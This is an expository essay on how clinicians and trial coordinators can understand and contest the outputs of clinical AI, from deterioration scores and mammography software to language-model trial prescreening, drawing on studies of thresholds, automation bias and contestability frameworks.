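# Explaining and contesting algorithmic outputs in clinical decision support and trial recruitment

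## Clinical decision support and the people who oversee it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or research worker information or advice to help them make a decision about a particular patient. Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, traces its history from expert systems such as MYCIN, which applied rules written by people, to statistical models, then to the deep neural networks of the 2010s and the large language models that now process doctors' free-text notes. A physician who disagrees with a rule-based system can look up the rule and argue with it, but a learned model, as Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, applies patterns from earlier patients' data, and no single line in it corresponds to the advice on the screen.

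A system's output is what it returns for one case. Hospitals and trial teams mostly leave the decision to an overseer, a person whose job is to check outputs and who has the authority to reject them. The value of that check depends on practical matters, such as which outputs reach the overseer and how much time she has for each.

### A score, a mark on a scan and a trial label

The Epic Deterioration Index, made by the health-record company Epic Systems, is meant to detect earlier when hospital patients are getting worse, which can go unnoticed for hours. Every 15 minutes, it uses 31 clinical measures from the patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes its use at Stanford Hospital. When the score reaches 65, an alert goes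 to the patient's nurse and physician, who must hold a short structured meeting and work through a checklist of possible causes, but treatment decisions are left to them.

Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score just reached 65 with those whose highest score fell just short. At this cut-off, the alert lowered the risk of an emergency-team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by an estimated 10.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (0.8 to 20.1), and made no clear difference to deaths. The comparison tests the score, the alert and the meeting together, so much of the benefit may come from the meeting. More broadly, *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an August 2026 overview of reviews, found only limited and inconsistent evidence that such scores help hospital patients.

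If the score stays low for a patient who is getting worse, help may come late, and such delays are associated with longer stays and more deaths. A single needless alert does less harm, but the harm adds up because each one takes nurses and intensive-care beds away from other patients, and staff who get many of them learn to ignore them.

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read with software from the company Vara. The software tags the least suspicious examinations "normal". It also has a feature its makers call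 a safety net. The radiologist first reads the images unaided. If she finds nothing suspicious in an examination that the software rates highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspect region, and she accepts or rejects the suggestion.

Among 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the software, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Accepting a false alert can bring a healthy woman weeks of anxiety and perhaps a biopsy. A cancer that both the software and the radiologists miss keeps growing until it causes symptoms or the next screening finds it. Some of these cancers are not visible on the screening images. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 cancers that were found between screening rounds. Another AI model had scored 19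 of them as low risk, and radiologists who reviewed the images of those 19 judged that 12 had shown no sign of cancer at the time.

The trial label indicates whether a patient could join a particular clinical trial. Every trial has eligibility criteria, such as diagnosis, earlier treatment and current medication. Trial coordinators usually compare patient records with these criteria by hand, which is slow because many of the facts they need are in free-text notes, as *Translating evidence into practice* explains. Prescreening software searches the records before the formal screening.

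Researchers at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham randomly assigned 4,476 patients to be prescreened for a heart failure trial either by hand or with RECTIFIER, a language-model tool. According to the group's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, the tool checked notes and other record data against the criteria, staff briefly reviewed the charts it had labelled eligible, and other staff then phoned the patients. This process found 458 eligible patients, of whom 35 enrolled, compared with 284 eligible and 19 enrolled when staff prescreened by hand. Such a steep drop from eligible to enrolled is normal because, as *From matching to facilitation* points out, someone must still raise the trial with the patient, the patient must consent, and the practical arrangements must work out.

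Newer systems return more than a yes or no. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one such system, TrialGPT 2.0, at several American centres. The system takes in the patient's information, a list of available trials and a local policy on which trials to prefer. For each trial, it gives a rank, a category from "Highly Recommended" to "Low Fit", and the reasons for and against, and it lists any missing information. Its designers separate eligibility from recommendation because a patient may meet every criterion of a trial that offers her little advantage over standard care. Clinicians still decide on referral, screening and enrolment.

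A wrong "eligible" wastes staff time and may raise a patient's hopes for nothing. If later checks also fail, the patient could receive a treatment the criteria were meant to protect them from. A patient wrongly labelled "not eligible" never hears of the trial, and in the RECTIFIER workflow staff reviewed only the charts labelled eligible, so nobody could notice the mistake. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, three language models missed between 8% and 17% of the eligible matches among 341 patient-trial pairs. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably miss fewer.

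### From a record to a probability

The Deterioration Index is a form of logistic regression, one of the simplest ways to turn a record into a probability. The model multiplies each input *x* by a weight *b*, adds up the results together with a fixed starting value, and squeezes the total *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In an invented example, a model starts at −4, then adds 1 for fast breathing and 1.5 if the patient needs oxygen. A patient with neither has a total of −4 and a probability of about 2%. A patient with both has a total of −1.5 and a probability of 18%. If the fast breathing turns out to be a typing error, the probability falls to 8%. In a real model, a computer rather than a person adjusts the weights until the predictions fit past patients' outcomes as closely as possible.

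Vendors often rescale a model's result, so clinicians can mistake the number on the screen for a probability. A Deterioration Index of 65 does not mean a 65% chance of deterioration. When Stanford tested the score on its own patients with an alert cut-off of 65, only about one in five alerts were followed by an event in the next 6 to 18 hours, and the alerts caught about one in five events.

### From a probability to advice

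A decision support system needs a threshold to turn a predicted probability into advice. The threshold is the probability (or the matching point on the score's scale) above which the system recommends action. The system can then err by flagging a case where the condition is absent (a false positive) or by missing one where it is present (a false negative).

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, ran the Deterioration Index and five other scores over 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 of the stays the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward. The counts for two possible thresholds of the index follow from their figures:

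| | Threshold 41 | Threshold 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 121,471 (33.5%) | 37,996 (10.5%) |
| Deteriorations caught | 13,685 (82.0%) | 8,967 (53.7%) |
| Deteriorations missed (false negatives) | 3,008 | 7,726 |
| Alerts without deterioration (false positives) | 107,786 | 29,029 |

Raising the model's threshold from 41 to 54 avoids nearly 79,000 false alarms but misses about 4,700 more deteriorations, or roughly one extra miss for every 17 false alarms avoided. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been for patients who stayed well because somebody acted in time. Nobody can determine from statistics whether avoiding 17 false alarms is worth one extra miss.

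That is a judgment about harm, and *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* shows how to write it down. Suppose that an unneeded intervention costs 5 units of harm, and that intervening when the disease is present saves 80. At the threshold probability *t* the expected loss from acting equals the expected gain:

$$5(1-t) = 80t, \qquad t = \frac{5}{5+80} \approx 0.06$$

The system should then recommend action for anyone with a risk above 6%. This calculation works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 6% of patients given a 6% risk have the disease. Someone who thinks the unneeded intervention is twice as harmful would get a threshold of about 11% from the same model. An overseer can therefore accept a patient's risk estimate and still object to the advice because she weighs the harms differently. Hospitals do set different thresholds. Stanford's threshold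 of 65 is well above both of those in the table, so a patient with the same score could trigger an alert in one hospital and not in another.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better model, and even a good model makes what Amann and colleagues distinguish as random and systematic errors. Random errors come from noise and mistakes in the data and can affect any patient. Systematic errors affect patients who differ from those in the training data, and an overseer who sees one case at a time may never notice the pattern.

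### Why large models are hard to inspect

The National Early Warning Score, which many hospitals use, assigns points for abnormal vital signs and adds them up. A nurse can calculate it on paper and see which reading pushed the total over the threshold. A logistic regression with 31 inputs takes more arithmetic, but each input still has one weight that an expert can examine. A neural network may have millions of weights, and large language models have billions. Each weight affects the result only in combination with many others, so someone could see every weight and still not know why the software marked a particular spot on a scan. Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle, because vendors can withhold even a simple formula.

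More opaque scores are not reliably more accurate, which makes their opacity harder to accept. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the most accurate score was eCART, a complex machine-learning model, which ranked a deteriorating patient above a stable one 89.5% of the time. But the paper-and-pencil score did so 82.9% of the time, more often than the Deterioration Index, at 80.8%.

### Who checks, and what checking can mean

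Treating clinicians oversee deterioration scores and scans. Nurses and physicians get the alerts from the scores, and radiologists see the marks on the scans. In prescreening, the overseer is usually a trial coordinator, who reviews flagged charts in bulk. The investigator, the physician responsible for the trial at that site, supervises the coordinator. Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, used synthetic cases to test a system that emails the investigator when a fact needed for eligibility is missing or unclear. Many hospitals also have a committee that decides which models to switch on and at what threshold. The committee seldom sees individual cases, but it can change a rule that affects many of them.

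An algorithm's output can determine how many people check it. In a Swedish screening trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that overall this arrangement caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without the software, with no more false alarms. But when the software underrated a woman's cancer, only one radiologist read her images, whereas two would have read them without the software.

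Patients are affected by an algorithm's output but do not oversee it, and they often do not know that an output exists. In the heart failure study, even the staff who phoned patients did not know whether software or a person had selected them. This precaution against bias also left the staff unable to tell a patient who asked.

An overseer may see, understand, override or contest an output, and these are easily confused. Seeing an output means only that it reached her. Understanding it means knowing what it rests on, for instance that a high score comes mainly from one breathing rate. Overriding it means deciding against it, as when a physician finds the patient comfortable and carries on as before. But if the breathing rate was a typing error, it is still in the record, and the software will use it again 15 minutes later. Contesting the output means challenging it on grounds relevant to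 the case and getting it corrected, here by having someone fix the entry so that the score changes. An overseer can override an output without understanding it, and she may understand one but have no way to get it changed. She can do none of the four when an output never reaches her, as happens when software sets a patient aside without notifying the trial coordinator.

Even an overseer with time and authority may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when a radiologist accepts a mark on healthy tissue.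 In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the software gave no warning of it.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. People are also least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been right, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when their shift is nearly over. These conditions are common in hospital work, and people may check a system less carefully because it is more accurate.

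Automation bias is hard to recognise from the outside because it looks much like well-founded trust. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. They may have been right to spend less time on the tagged examinations, since most of those images were easier, or the tag may have made them less careful. They still looked for problems in the tagged examinations and sent 8,032 of them to a conference, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer.

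## What it means to contest an algorithmic output

People who want explainable AI in medicine rarely agree on how much it should explain. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) describes two extremes: a hospital could have to show that a diagnosis is the best scientific explanation of all the patient's signs and symptoms, or only tell the patient that a machine produced it from their health data. Ploug and Holm argue that the right amount depends on the explanation's purpose, and that patients should learn enough to contest the diagnosis, a standard they call "effective contestability". European data protection law already gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but Ploug and Holm consider that right empty on its own, because a patient who can only say "I disagree" gives the hospital nothing to investigate.

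They name four things that a patient might contest, and for each they work out what she would need to know. This produces thirteen requirements:

| What the patient contests | Interest at stake | What she must be able to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The use of her data | Privacy, and protection from harm through wrong or outdated records | 1. The types of data used<br>2. Where the data came from |
| Bias | Protection from discrimination | 3. The data that the system learned from<br>4. Who labelled those data<br>5. Which biases somebody tested for |
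| Performance | Protection from harm through wrong diagnoses | 6. How well the system performs<br>7. Which tests established this<br>8. The key inputs behind her diagnosis<br>9. The alternative diagnoses and their probabilities<br>10. What would lead to a reconsideration |
| The division of labour | Protection from harm through badly organised work | 11. What the AI system did<br>12. What the health professionals did<br>13. Who is responsible for the decision |

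Items 8 to 10 are included because performance figures alone are a poor basis for an objection. A patient who learns that a system misses one cancer in ten still cannot identify anything her doctors failed to consider.

Few patients would want all thirteen, and a hospital does not have to offer them unprompted. The only duty Ploug and Holm impose in every case is to tell the patient that staff used advice from an AI system. Developers and hospitals must be able to provide the rest if she objects, and hospitals must train staff to help her judge whether she has a case. The staff who phoned patients in the heart failure study could not have met even the first duty, because they did not know which patients the software had selected. Ploug and Holm would hold doctors to a comparable standard, but with different questions, since some, such as those about training data, do not apply to doctors.

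### What an overseer needs beyond the list

A patient contests a diagnosis after it has been made, perhaps once in her life, while a trial coordinator may question many labels in a morning. The coordinator's objections are most useful before anyone has acted on the labels. She usually already knows how the staff share the work and who is responsible, but she lacks detail about the case.

Item 1, for instance, covers only the types of data behind a decision, such as "kidney function tests". To spot a mistake, the coordinator needs the value the software used, the date of the test and its place in the record. She also needs the threshold and the patient's distance from it, because a case just below the threshold deserves a second look more than one far below it. She can use a full list of the model's inputs to identify what she knows about the patient that the model lacked. A performance figure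 for patients like this one is more useful to her than an overall figure.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, a 2026 study with clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, senior clinicians treated outputs as hypotheses and repeatedly checked them against the patient's data curves. They checked most carefully when a case was ambiguous or when missing a warning sign would have serious consequences. Junior clinicians relied on the system more as a guide through large amounts of data.

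An overseer also needs a way to act on what she finds. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of contestability. In its example, software suggests a Gleason grade, which describes how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. A pathologist who disagrees overrides the grade and records the disagreement in her report, which triggers a review. Ploug and Holm's list covers only information, and they leave such mechanisms to separate work on designing systems that experts can challenge.

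### How much the model itself must reveal

Ploug and Holm present contestability as a modest demand compared with simulatability, which requires that a person could take the inputs and the model's weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Nobody could do that for a deep neural network, so a hospital that insisted on simulatability would have to give up some of the best-performing tools. Ploug and Holm argue that contestability takes money and staff training but doesn't reduce accuracy, because it makes "very weak demands" on the transparency of the model's procedure.

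Developers and hospitals can meet ten of the thirteen items without examining how the model handled a particular patient. Developers can document the training data and the tests, and hospitals can document who does what. Items 8 to 10 concern the individual output. Item 8 is the hardest of these to meet, because the hospital must identify the inputs that actually produced the diagnosis.

Anyone can see which inputs mattered from the weights of a logistic regression, but for a neural network a second program usually has to estimate this. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) points out that such estimates only approximate the model's computations, and that users may be unable to tell how faithful the approximation is. Explanations of the same output can also conflict. Rahman and colleagues discuss this "disagreement problem" in their study of critical-care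 staff in Australia.

An unfaithful answer to item 8 can seriously weaken an objection. Suppose a hospital tells a patient that her high risk score came mainly from a blood result, but the model relied on an old entry about a disease she never had. She repeats the blood test, gets the same result, and drops an objection she could have won.

One way to check an explanation is to change the supposedly important input and run the model again. This tests what Innani and colleagues call "causal validity". If software highlights a region of a tissue slide as the reason for a high cancer grade, covering that region should weaken the prediction. The test is imperfect because a slide with a blank patch doesn't look like real tissue, and the model may react to the patch itself. But it doesn't require access to the model's inner workings.

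Item 10 raises a similar problem. It could mean only that doctors will reconsider after a new scan, which the hospital can write down in advance. But if it means the changes in the patient's data that would alter the output, someone has to run the model to find them. So Ploug and Holm are right that a model can be contestable without being transparent, but they understate the access that contesting requires. Someone has to be able to query the working model about this patient, and a vendor can refuse that just as it can refuse to publish the formula.

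### Four ways in which a decision can be wrong

An overseer who contests an output claims that something is wrong with it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show that this claim can mean several things, some much stronger than others. Their examples come from lending and cheating in exams, but the definitions also apply to trial recruitment.

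They begin with a fact *y* that the decision maker cares about and cannot observe in advance. In prescreening, *y* is 1 if patient *i* would pass formal screening and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision simply matches the fact:

$$d^*(i) = y^{(i)}$$

"Normatively" here refers to the decision maker's own aim, such as finding every patient who would pass, not to whether that aim is good.

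Staff have to infer *y* from features *x*, such as age and blood results. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a patient with those features passes, and let τ be the threshold. The epistemically correct decision is the one that the features warrant:

$$p(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x), \qquad d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nobody knows *p* exactly either. The software uses an estimate of it, written $\hat p$, and applies it to the features as they stand in the record, written $\tilde x$, which may contain mistakes. This gives the actual decision:

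$$\hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from $d^*(i)$, and epistemically contestable if it differs from $d(x)$. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker claims about the neighbourhood of a case, meaning all the sets of features close to the recorded ones. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the software decides wrongly for at least one point in that neighbourhood. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its probability is wrong for at least one such point.

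An invented case can illustrate all four. A heart failure trial admits adults under 85 whose eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, is at least 30. Software estimates each patient's chance of passing formal screening and puts her on the coordinator's list if the chance exceeds 0.30. The latest eGFR in the record of a 67-year-old woman is 28. Kidney readings fluctuate, so some patients with such a record do pass after a repeat test. The software puts her chance at 0.12 and leaves her off the list. A coordinator who looks into the case might discover any of the following:

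| Level | Formal condition | What the coordinator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | $\hat d(\tilde x) \neq d^*(i)$ | A new test gives an eGFR of 41, and the woman meets every other criterion. She would pass. |
| Epistemic contestability | $\hat d(\tilde x) \neq d(x)$ | The laboratory measured 58 and somebody typed 28. Of patients with her true features, 65% pass. |
| Somewhere contestability | $\hat d(x') \neq d(x')$ for some $x'$ near $\tilde x$ | The software lists a 66-year-old whose record is otherwise identical. A year of age should make no difference here, so one of the two decisions is wrong. |
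| Somewhere inaccuracy | $\hat p(x') \neq p(x')$ for some $x'$ near $\tilde x$ | With an eGFR of 29 in place of 28, the estimate falls to 0.10. Healthier kidneys should not lower her chance, so at least one estimate is wrong. |

The new test result gives the coordinator the strongest reason to put the woman on the list, even though the software may have worked perfectly. If 12 in 100 patients with records like hers are eligible, the trial's own threshold leaves all 100 off the list, including her and the 11 others who qualify.

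In the case of the typing error, the coordinator does not yet know whether the woman would pass screening. She might fail on another criterion, and the software would then have been right only by luck. But the coordinator can insist on the correction without waiting for the screening result, because the trial's rule is to list anyone whose chance of passing exceeds 30%, and her true features give her a 65% chance.

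Neither of the other two findings would justify changing the decision for this woman. The software may be wrong about the 66-year-old but right about her, and estimates of 0.12 and 0.10 lead to the same decision. Most models make some errors like these, so finding one is only a reason to look further. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three common explanation methods, even combined with sound human intuitions, can only produce findings at these two lower levels. They accept three kinds of evidence as strong enough to overturn a decision: a wrong input, disagreement among equally good models, or a relevant fact that the model did not use.

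They also rank the levels logically. An epistemically wrong decision implies an error somewhere in the neighbourhood, and a wrong decision in the neighbourhood implies an inaccurate probability there. This ranking holds only if the record is correct. In the case of the typing error, the software could make the right decision for every possible set of features and still make the wrong one for this woman, because it received the wrong number. An expert who examined the model would find no fault in it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise traces some wrong decisions to sources outside the model's internal logic.

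The scheme holds decision makers to their own rules, so it suits disputes that people settle by talking. The coordinator only has to show the investigator that the trial has missed a patient it was meant to include, not that it should admit different kinds of patients. The scheme leaves out objections to the rules themselves, for instance that a threshold of 0.30 denies too many patients their only chance of a new treatment. Freiesleben and colleagues accept such ethical grounds for contesting but do not try to define them. They also assume that both sides want the correct decision, which fails if a patient is desperate to enter a trial whose criteria exist to keep her safe.

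The definitions also depend on what *y* stands for, and in medicine people can disagree about that without noticing. TrialGPT 2.0 avoids this confusion by reporting eligibility and recommendation separately, so a patient can correctly be labeled both "eligible" and "low fit".

### Changing the decision or changing the facts

Someone who receives an unwelcome decision can also accept it and try to change the facts behind it. Computer scientists call this recourse and have studied it far more than contesting. Suppose a trial excludes anyone who has taken a certain drug in the past 30 days, and software labels a patient "not eligible" because the drug is on her medication list. If she still takes the drug, the label is right, and her recourse is to stop taking it, if her doctor agrees, and qualify after 30 days. If she stopped months ago and nobody updated the list, the label is wrong, and she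 or the coordinator should contest it.

Learning that a patient would be eligible for a trial without a certain drug can lead her doctor to contest the result or to stop the drug, and the wrong choice can hurt her. If the software confused her medicine with a prohibited one that has a similar name, and her doctor accepts the label without checking it, she may give up a drug she needs to satisfy a rule that never applied to her.

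Recourse, as Freiesleben and colleagues use the term, must change the underlying fact as well as the decision. Repeating a kidney test until one reading clears the limit does not count, because it changes the decision but not the patient's kidney function. Many trial criteria allow no recourse, since a patient cannot become younger or undo earlier chemotherapy. If she is wrongly labelled ineligible on such a criterion, she can join the trial only by contesting the label.

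*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* limits contesting to decisions already made, and defines contestability as the provision of information that a person can use to demand that the decision be revoked. This definition is narrower than others in use, some of which include any human intervention that protects people from unjust or unaccountable systems. Much of Ploug and Holm's list would fall outside it. Items 3 to 7, on training data and testing, mainly help someone argue that the hospital should not use the system on anybody. They support an objection to a single output only if they reveal something relevant to that patient, such as that the developers trained the model on very few people of her age.

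### Whether contesting requires an explanation

An overseer who sees only a score can still disagree with it, but whether she can contest it is part of a wider dispute about explainability in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the subject and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

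The case for explanation often starts from professional responsibility. Professional guidance holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI, and *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* argues that this principle is harder to defend when they cannot realistically question the output. Some of the writers whom Blackman and Veerapen quote go further, arguing that if an unexplained output contradicts a doctor's diagnosis, she has no rational way to decide between the two, because she cannot tell whether the software detected something she missed. If she follows the output and the patient is harmed, she cannot show that following it was reasonable. She may still follow it just to avoid blame.

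Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, adds that a doctor who cannot explain a decision to the patient gives less effective and less respectful care. Chan would allow black boxes, meaning systems whose workings the user cannot follow, for patients in dire straits, but would otherwise have doctors use them only as they would a spellchecker, where they can confirm the result themselves. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that people who allocate scarce medical resources with AI owe an explanation as a matter of fair procedure.

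Blackman and Veerapen are not persuaded, except about systems that make decisions on their own. They observe that clinicians routinely use practice guidelines, although about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence. A doctor weighs a guideline against everything else she knows about the patient, and she can treat an unexplained output the same way. If something goes wrong, the question is whether her reasoning met the standard of care, and good reasoning sometimes leads to bad outcomes. They prefer this comparison to the more common one with MRI scanners, because radiologists who interpret MRI images understand the physics behind them.

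The comparison is better at defending the doctor's conduct than at explaining what it means to contest an output. A guideline specifies which patients it covers and what to do for them. A doctor who thinks it doesn't fit her patient can name the condition the patient fails to meet, even if the recommendation rests only on opinion. An unexplained score gives her no condition to dispute. She can set the score aside after weighing the other evidence, but that overrides the score without changing it.

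Blackman and Veerapen also pose a dilemma about treatment advice: a clinician who has other knowledge can manage without an explanation, and one who has none couldn't judge it. Most overseers fall between these two cases. For example, a coordinator may have no idea how likely a patient is to pass screening but still see at once that the kidney result behind the label is two years old.

The best-known argument for putting accuracy first comes from a 2019 paper by the ethicist Alex John London. As Hatherley and colleagues recount it, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. *The Deception of Certainty* describes another part of the argument, that other people cannot inspect a clinician's own reasoning. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. In a passage that Blackman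 and Veerapen quote, London recalls that surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London therefore puts careful testing ahead of explanation. If an opaque model finds 90 cancers in a group of patients and a transparent one finds 85, choosing the transparent one delays five diagnoses. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is proof of some benefit that outweighs such losses.

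One reply in Blackman and Veerapen's review concerns the lithium example. A doctor who prescribes lithium does not know how it acts on the brain, but she does know which facts about the patient led her to choose it, and a colleague can dispute them. When a black box recommends a drug, she does not know which facts led to the recommendation either. This reply is hard to rebut when the aim is to contest an output, because accuracy describes a model's results over many patients. A doctor who knows that a system is right 95 times in 100 cannot tell from that figure which five outputs are wrong and ought to be contested.

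Test results may also fail to carry over to a new setting. The review describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that openness about how developers trained and tested a model would reveal such weaknesses without explaining individual outputs. That is probably right for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, but such openness helps less when nobody has noticed that a particular image is of poor quality.

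Hatherley and colleagues argue that an accurate model benefits patients only if clinicians use its outputs well, and that people more readily reject advice from a system they find opaque, even one that has performed well. A somewhat less accurate model that clinicians understand could therefore do more good. It is less certain how many clinicians want this understanding. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews about software that reads heart tracings. Most of the clinicians interviewed had no particular wish to know how the software reached a result as long as it was highly accurate. One, who felt overwhelmed with information, said "I actually want to know less". Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts on AI tests for cancer rated performance as essential and explainability as recommended.

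The two sides also disagree about whether explainable models have to be less accurate. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who considers the trade-off a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as laboratory values. Blackman and Veerapen reply that, mathematically, a search limited to explainable models can at best match a search of all models. This is true of the best model anybody could build, but a hospital has to choose among existing models. Among the warning scores compared at Yale New Haven, the more opaque ones were not reliably more accurate.

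A model that predicted how severe a patient's pneumonia would become treated asthma as protective, because hospitals had been giving patients with asthma such intensive care that they did better than others. Supporters of explanation conclude that clinicians must be able to see what a model relies on. London answers that the model may have been right about outcomes under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. In the terms of Freiesleben and colleagues, the two uses have different prediction targets, or *y*. An explanation would have helped a clinician notice the problem, but the decisive objection is about what the score predicts, which a developer can state in the manual.

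Hatherley and colleagues draw a related distinction between explaining how a system reached a judgment and justifying that judgment by giving reasons to think it is a good one. If software highlights part of a breast scan, a doctor who disagrees learns which area influenced the output but gets little reason to change her mind. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) is more hopeful, arguing that even an approximate explanation can help users understand how a system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and software, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

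How much an overseer needs an explanation depends on what else she can check. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge it for herself, and a coordinator can compare a trial label with the chart, one criterion at a time. Both can use the software like Chan's spellchecker. A nurse who gets a high deterioration score for a patient who looks well has less to check, because examining the patient now cannot show her what will happen over the next 12 hours. Unless she can see which readings raised the score, she cannot tell a false alarm from an early warning.

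### A working test for an overseer

An overseer can contest a particular output only if four conditions are all met: grounds, means, authority and effect.

She has grounds to contest this output if she can give a reason that counts against it, given what the decision is meant to achieve. A mistyped eGFR or a new test result qualifies, but a general distrust of software or an odd estimate for another patient does not. She may also have grounds to object to the threshold, but then she is contesting a rule that applies to everyone, and she should say so.

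A person has the means to contest an output only if she receives it, can see the values behind it and compare them with the record, and has time to do so. In the RECTIFIER workflow, staff lacked the means to contest any "not eligible" label, even when a quick look at the chart would have revealed a typing error.

Authority to act on an objection depends on the hospital's rules and the kind of objection. A coordinator may be free to put a patient back on the list for formal screening, while only the investigator can decide that she meets a disputed criterion. Changing the threshold usually requires approval from the committee that set it. An overseer who needs permission from someone she cannot reach before the list closes has little authority in practice.

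The objection has an effect if it changes what happens to the patient and corrects whatever produced the error. Suppose the coordinator adds the 67-year-old woman to the list by hand but leaves the incorrect 28 in her record. She gets her screening appointment, but the next search for trial participants with healthy kidneys will miss her. If the coordinator corrects the record but nobody reruns the search, she stays off the list for the trial that is recruiting now.

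## How a trial-recruitment output is produced and challenged

The typing error that kept the 67-year-old woman off the list was in her record before the software read it, but the software also makes mistakes of its own. A prescreening system splits a trial's entry rules into separate criteria, retrieves passages from the patient's record, judges each criterion, combines the judgments into one label, and ranks the results for a person to review. A mistake at any of these steps can produce the same wrong label, so an overseer who sees only the label cannot tell which step went wrong.

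*Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) calls a search trial-centred when an investigator looks through a hospital's records for patients who suit one trial, and patient-centred when a doctor or patient looks for trials that suit one person. The doctor or patient will at least notice an empty result, but in a trial-centred search, such as the one RECTIFIER performs, nobody is waiting for an answer about any particular patient.

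### Splitting the criteria

La Rosa, Vaterkowski and colleagues interviewed 25 people in France who work on recruitment for cancer trials or build tools for it (*The Truth Is, We Must Miss Some*, 2024). One oncologist said a trial usually has 60 criteria. Many of them contain exceptions. Suppose a heart failure trial excludes anyone who has taken a certain blood thinner, unless they stopped at least 30 days ago. If the software ignores the exception, it will reject a man who stopped the drug in March and could join in June.

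*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* names two typical faults in software that turns criteria into database queries. One is hallucination, in which the software makes up content, such as a condition that is not in the protocol. The other is a mapping error, in which the software links a term to the wrong medical code.

The investigator is most likely to notice when the software has misstated a protocol rule, because she knows what each rule is for. She needs to see the software's version next to the protocol's wording. Comparing the two carefully before the search begins protects every patient in it. A coordinator who checks charts one at a time may take much longer to find the fault, because each rejection looks reasonable under the software's version of the rule.

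### Retrieving passages from the record

A patient's record can contain years of notes, and having a language model read all of them for every criterion is expensive. Many systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a cheaper program picks out the passages closest in meaning to the criterion and the language model reads only those. Blood (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*, estimates that RECTIFIER would cost about 150 times as much without retrieval.

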